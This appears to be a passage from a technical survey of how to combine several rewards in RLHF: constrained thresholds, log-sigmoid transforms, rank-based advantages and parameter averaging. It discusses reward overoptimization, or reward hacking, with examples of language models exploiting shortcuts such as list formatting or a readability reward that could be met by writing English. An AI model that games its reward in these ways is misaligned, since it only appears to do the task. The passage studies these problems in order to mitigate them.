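In a weighted sum, an extra point on a reward adds the same amount however high the reward already is. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) replaced the fixed weights with targets. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured word overlap with a reference reply (METEOR), and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking or informing. In place of human judgement, they used an average of other automatic measures of text quality.

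Training on either reward alone made quality rise and then fall. The reward value at the peak is called a proxy point, because beyond it the reward no longer works as a proxy for quality. A surface fitted to quality as a function of both rewards peaked at different reward values. Thresholds from this joint peak worked better than thresholds from the separate peaks, so the correlation between rewards affects how far each one is worth increasing.

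The best version of their method stays as close as possible to the original model while holding each reward's average at its threshold θ_i. Training works on

−KL + sum of μ_i·(E[r_i] − θ_i)

where the multiplier μ_i grows while the reward is below its threshold and shrinks when it is above. Each multiplier is a weight that adjusts itself, so in principle the reward's scale drops out: measuring a reward in units that make its scores ten times larger leads to a multiplier ten times smaller. In practice, the researchers kept the multipliers within fixed bounds for stability, so a reward with a tiny spread might never get enough weight.

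This version gave better quality than PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers had picked those weights from ten trial runs. It also held up better when training lasted three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10% higher or lower made the results worse. The method therefore addresses both scale and faulty rewards, but it depends on knowing where each reward stops being useful. Finding those points takes repeated checks against the true objective, and the researchers used about ten runs to do it. A search that adjusted the thresholds within a single run saved much of that computation, although it sometimes settled on a local peak. The experiments used only two rewards and GPT-2, so it is unclear how the method would behave with a dozen rewards on a modern model.

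*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to one learned reward model and keeps the most conservative proxy point from several runs. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) instead uses thresholds as minimums that the other rewards must stay above while training improves one primary reward. The usual guarantees cover only the average over a run, not the final model, a theoretical weakness that Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge and the 2026 paper addresses.

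### Flattening rewards that are already high

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, get a softer threshold by transforming each reward before adding it:

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Here r_ref is the score of a reference answer that counts as good enough. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that a rater prefers the new answer to the reference, so u is the log of the probability that the answer is good. Adding logs multiplies the probabilities, so if raters judge each property independently, the sum is the log of the probability that an answer is good in every respect.

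Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw scores have the same sum. After the transformation, exponential weighting favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8, because 0.9 × 0.9 is 1.8 times 0.45 × 0.99.

The slope of u is 1 − σ(r − r_ref), so the transformation shrinks a reward's spread most where answers are already good. Differences in reward shrink to a tenth of their size near an answer that beats the reference 90% of the time, but keep nine tenths of it near one that beats the reference 10% of the time. The effective weight therefore shifts towards whichever property is still poor, even though the nominal weights stay the same.

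The researchers trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO to be both helpful and harmless. Its answers beat the original model's median on both properties more often with the transformed sum than with the best of nine weightings of the raw rewards. The transformed sum also did better with best-of-n, which involves no training. In runs with one reward, the transformation reduced the model's use of two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, and applying the log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt made results worse.

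Finding the references takes the most work. For harmlessness, the researchers used variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per prompt and trained models to predict a high percentile of the scores. The choice of reference then acts as a weight, because a reward with a low reference flattens sooner.

The transformation limits how much a model can gain from a faulty reward, but it doesn't remove differences in scale. Below the reference, u is nearly a straight line, so a reward with large score gaps still dominates. Scores from a reward model with tiny gaps, like ArmoRM, would stay near the middle of the curve and hardly be flattened. GRPO could undo part of the effect. If every answer to a prompt is well above every reference, the totals differ very little, and dividing by their standard deviation enlarges those differences again. *Reward Hacking in the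 Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, still lists bounding and reshaping rewards as current remedies.

### Ranks in place of scores

Because the score gaps of Bradley–Terry reward models are unreliable, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, use only the order of the scores. The best of G answers gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the rest lie at equal distances in between:

A = 2 − 4·(rank − 1)/(G − 1)

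An extreme score can't count for more than +2, which protects against the heavy tails described earlier. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summaries and chat, using a Skywork reward model and eight answers per prompt. Ranks led to higher rewards than GRPO throughout training, and a language-model judge preferred their answers at most checkpoints. Part of the faster progress may come from larger steps, since the average squared advantage with eight answers is 1.7 times GRPO's. The policy also moved away from its starting point faster.

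These runs used one reward. With several, the effect of ranking depends on whether it happens before or after the rewards are added. Ranking the totals doesn't stop one reward from dominating, because the dominant reward determines the order of the totals. Ranking each reward separately and then adding the ranks removes the differences in scale, but it gives every reward without ties the same variance. It can therefore inflate trivial differences, as per-reward normalization does, and a yes-or-no reward would need a rule for ties.

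Rewards that depend on the rest of the group can also have a fixed average. For example, if each answer's reward is the share of the other answers it beats, the group's average is always one half, however good the answers are. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that such a term can't change the average reward that training is supposed to raise, but GRPO still amplifies the term by a factor of G/(G − 1). A developer who adds ranks or win rates to other rewards should therefore log the raw scores too, because the average rank stays the same even when the answers improve.

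### Training separate models and averaging them

Developers can also avoid adding rewards altogether. In the method that Ramé and colleagues called "rewarded soups" in 2023, they start from one model, fine-tune a separate copy on each reward, and average the copies' parameters. If training on reward i changes the parameters by Δ_i, the final model is the original plus

λ_1·Δ_1 + ... + λ_K·Δ_K

where the coefficients λ add up to one. The rewards never compete within a group, so one with a large spread can't drown out the others. The developer can try many values of λ after training and test each mixture directly, whereas changing the weights in a sum requires a new run.

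For a single small step, each Δ_i follows the gradient of one reward, so the weighted average follows a weighted sum of the gradients. If every copy trains with GRPO, which divides by the spread of that copy's only reward, the result resembles per-reward normalization with weights λ. Over a long run the two methods can differ, because each copy keeps learning from its own answers.

The method addresses scale, but it requires one training run per reward, and the copies must stay similar enough for their averaged parameters to form a working model. It doesn't resolve conflicts, since opposite changes cancel in the average. If a reward is faulty, the method may do worse than a sum, because no other reward constrains the copy trained on it. In the translation experiments, a copy trained only on readability would lose no reward by writing English, and averaging could carry part of that habit into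 the final model.
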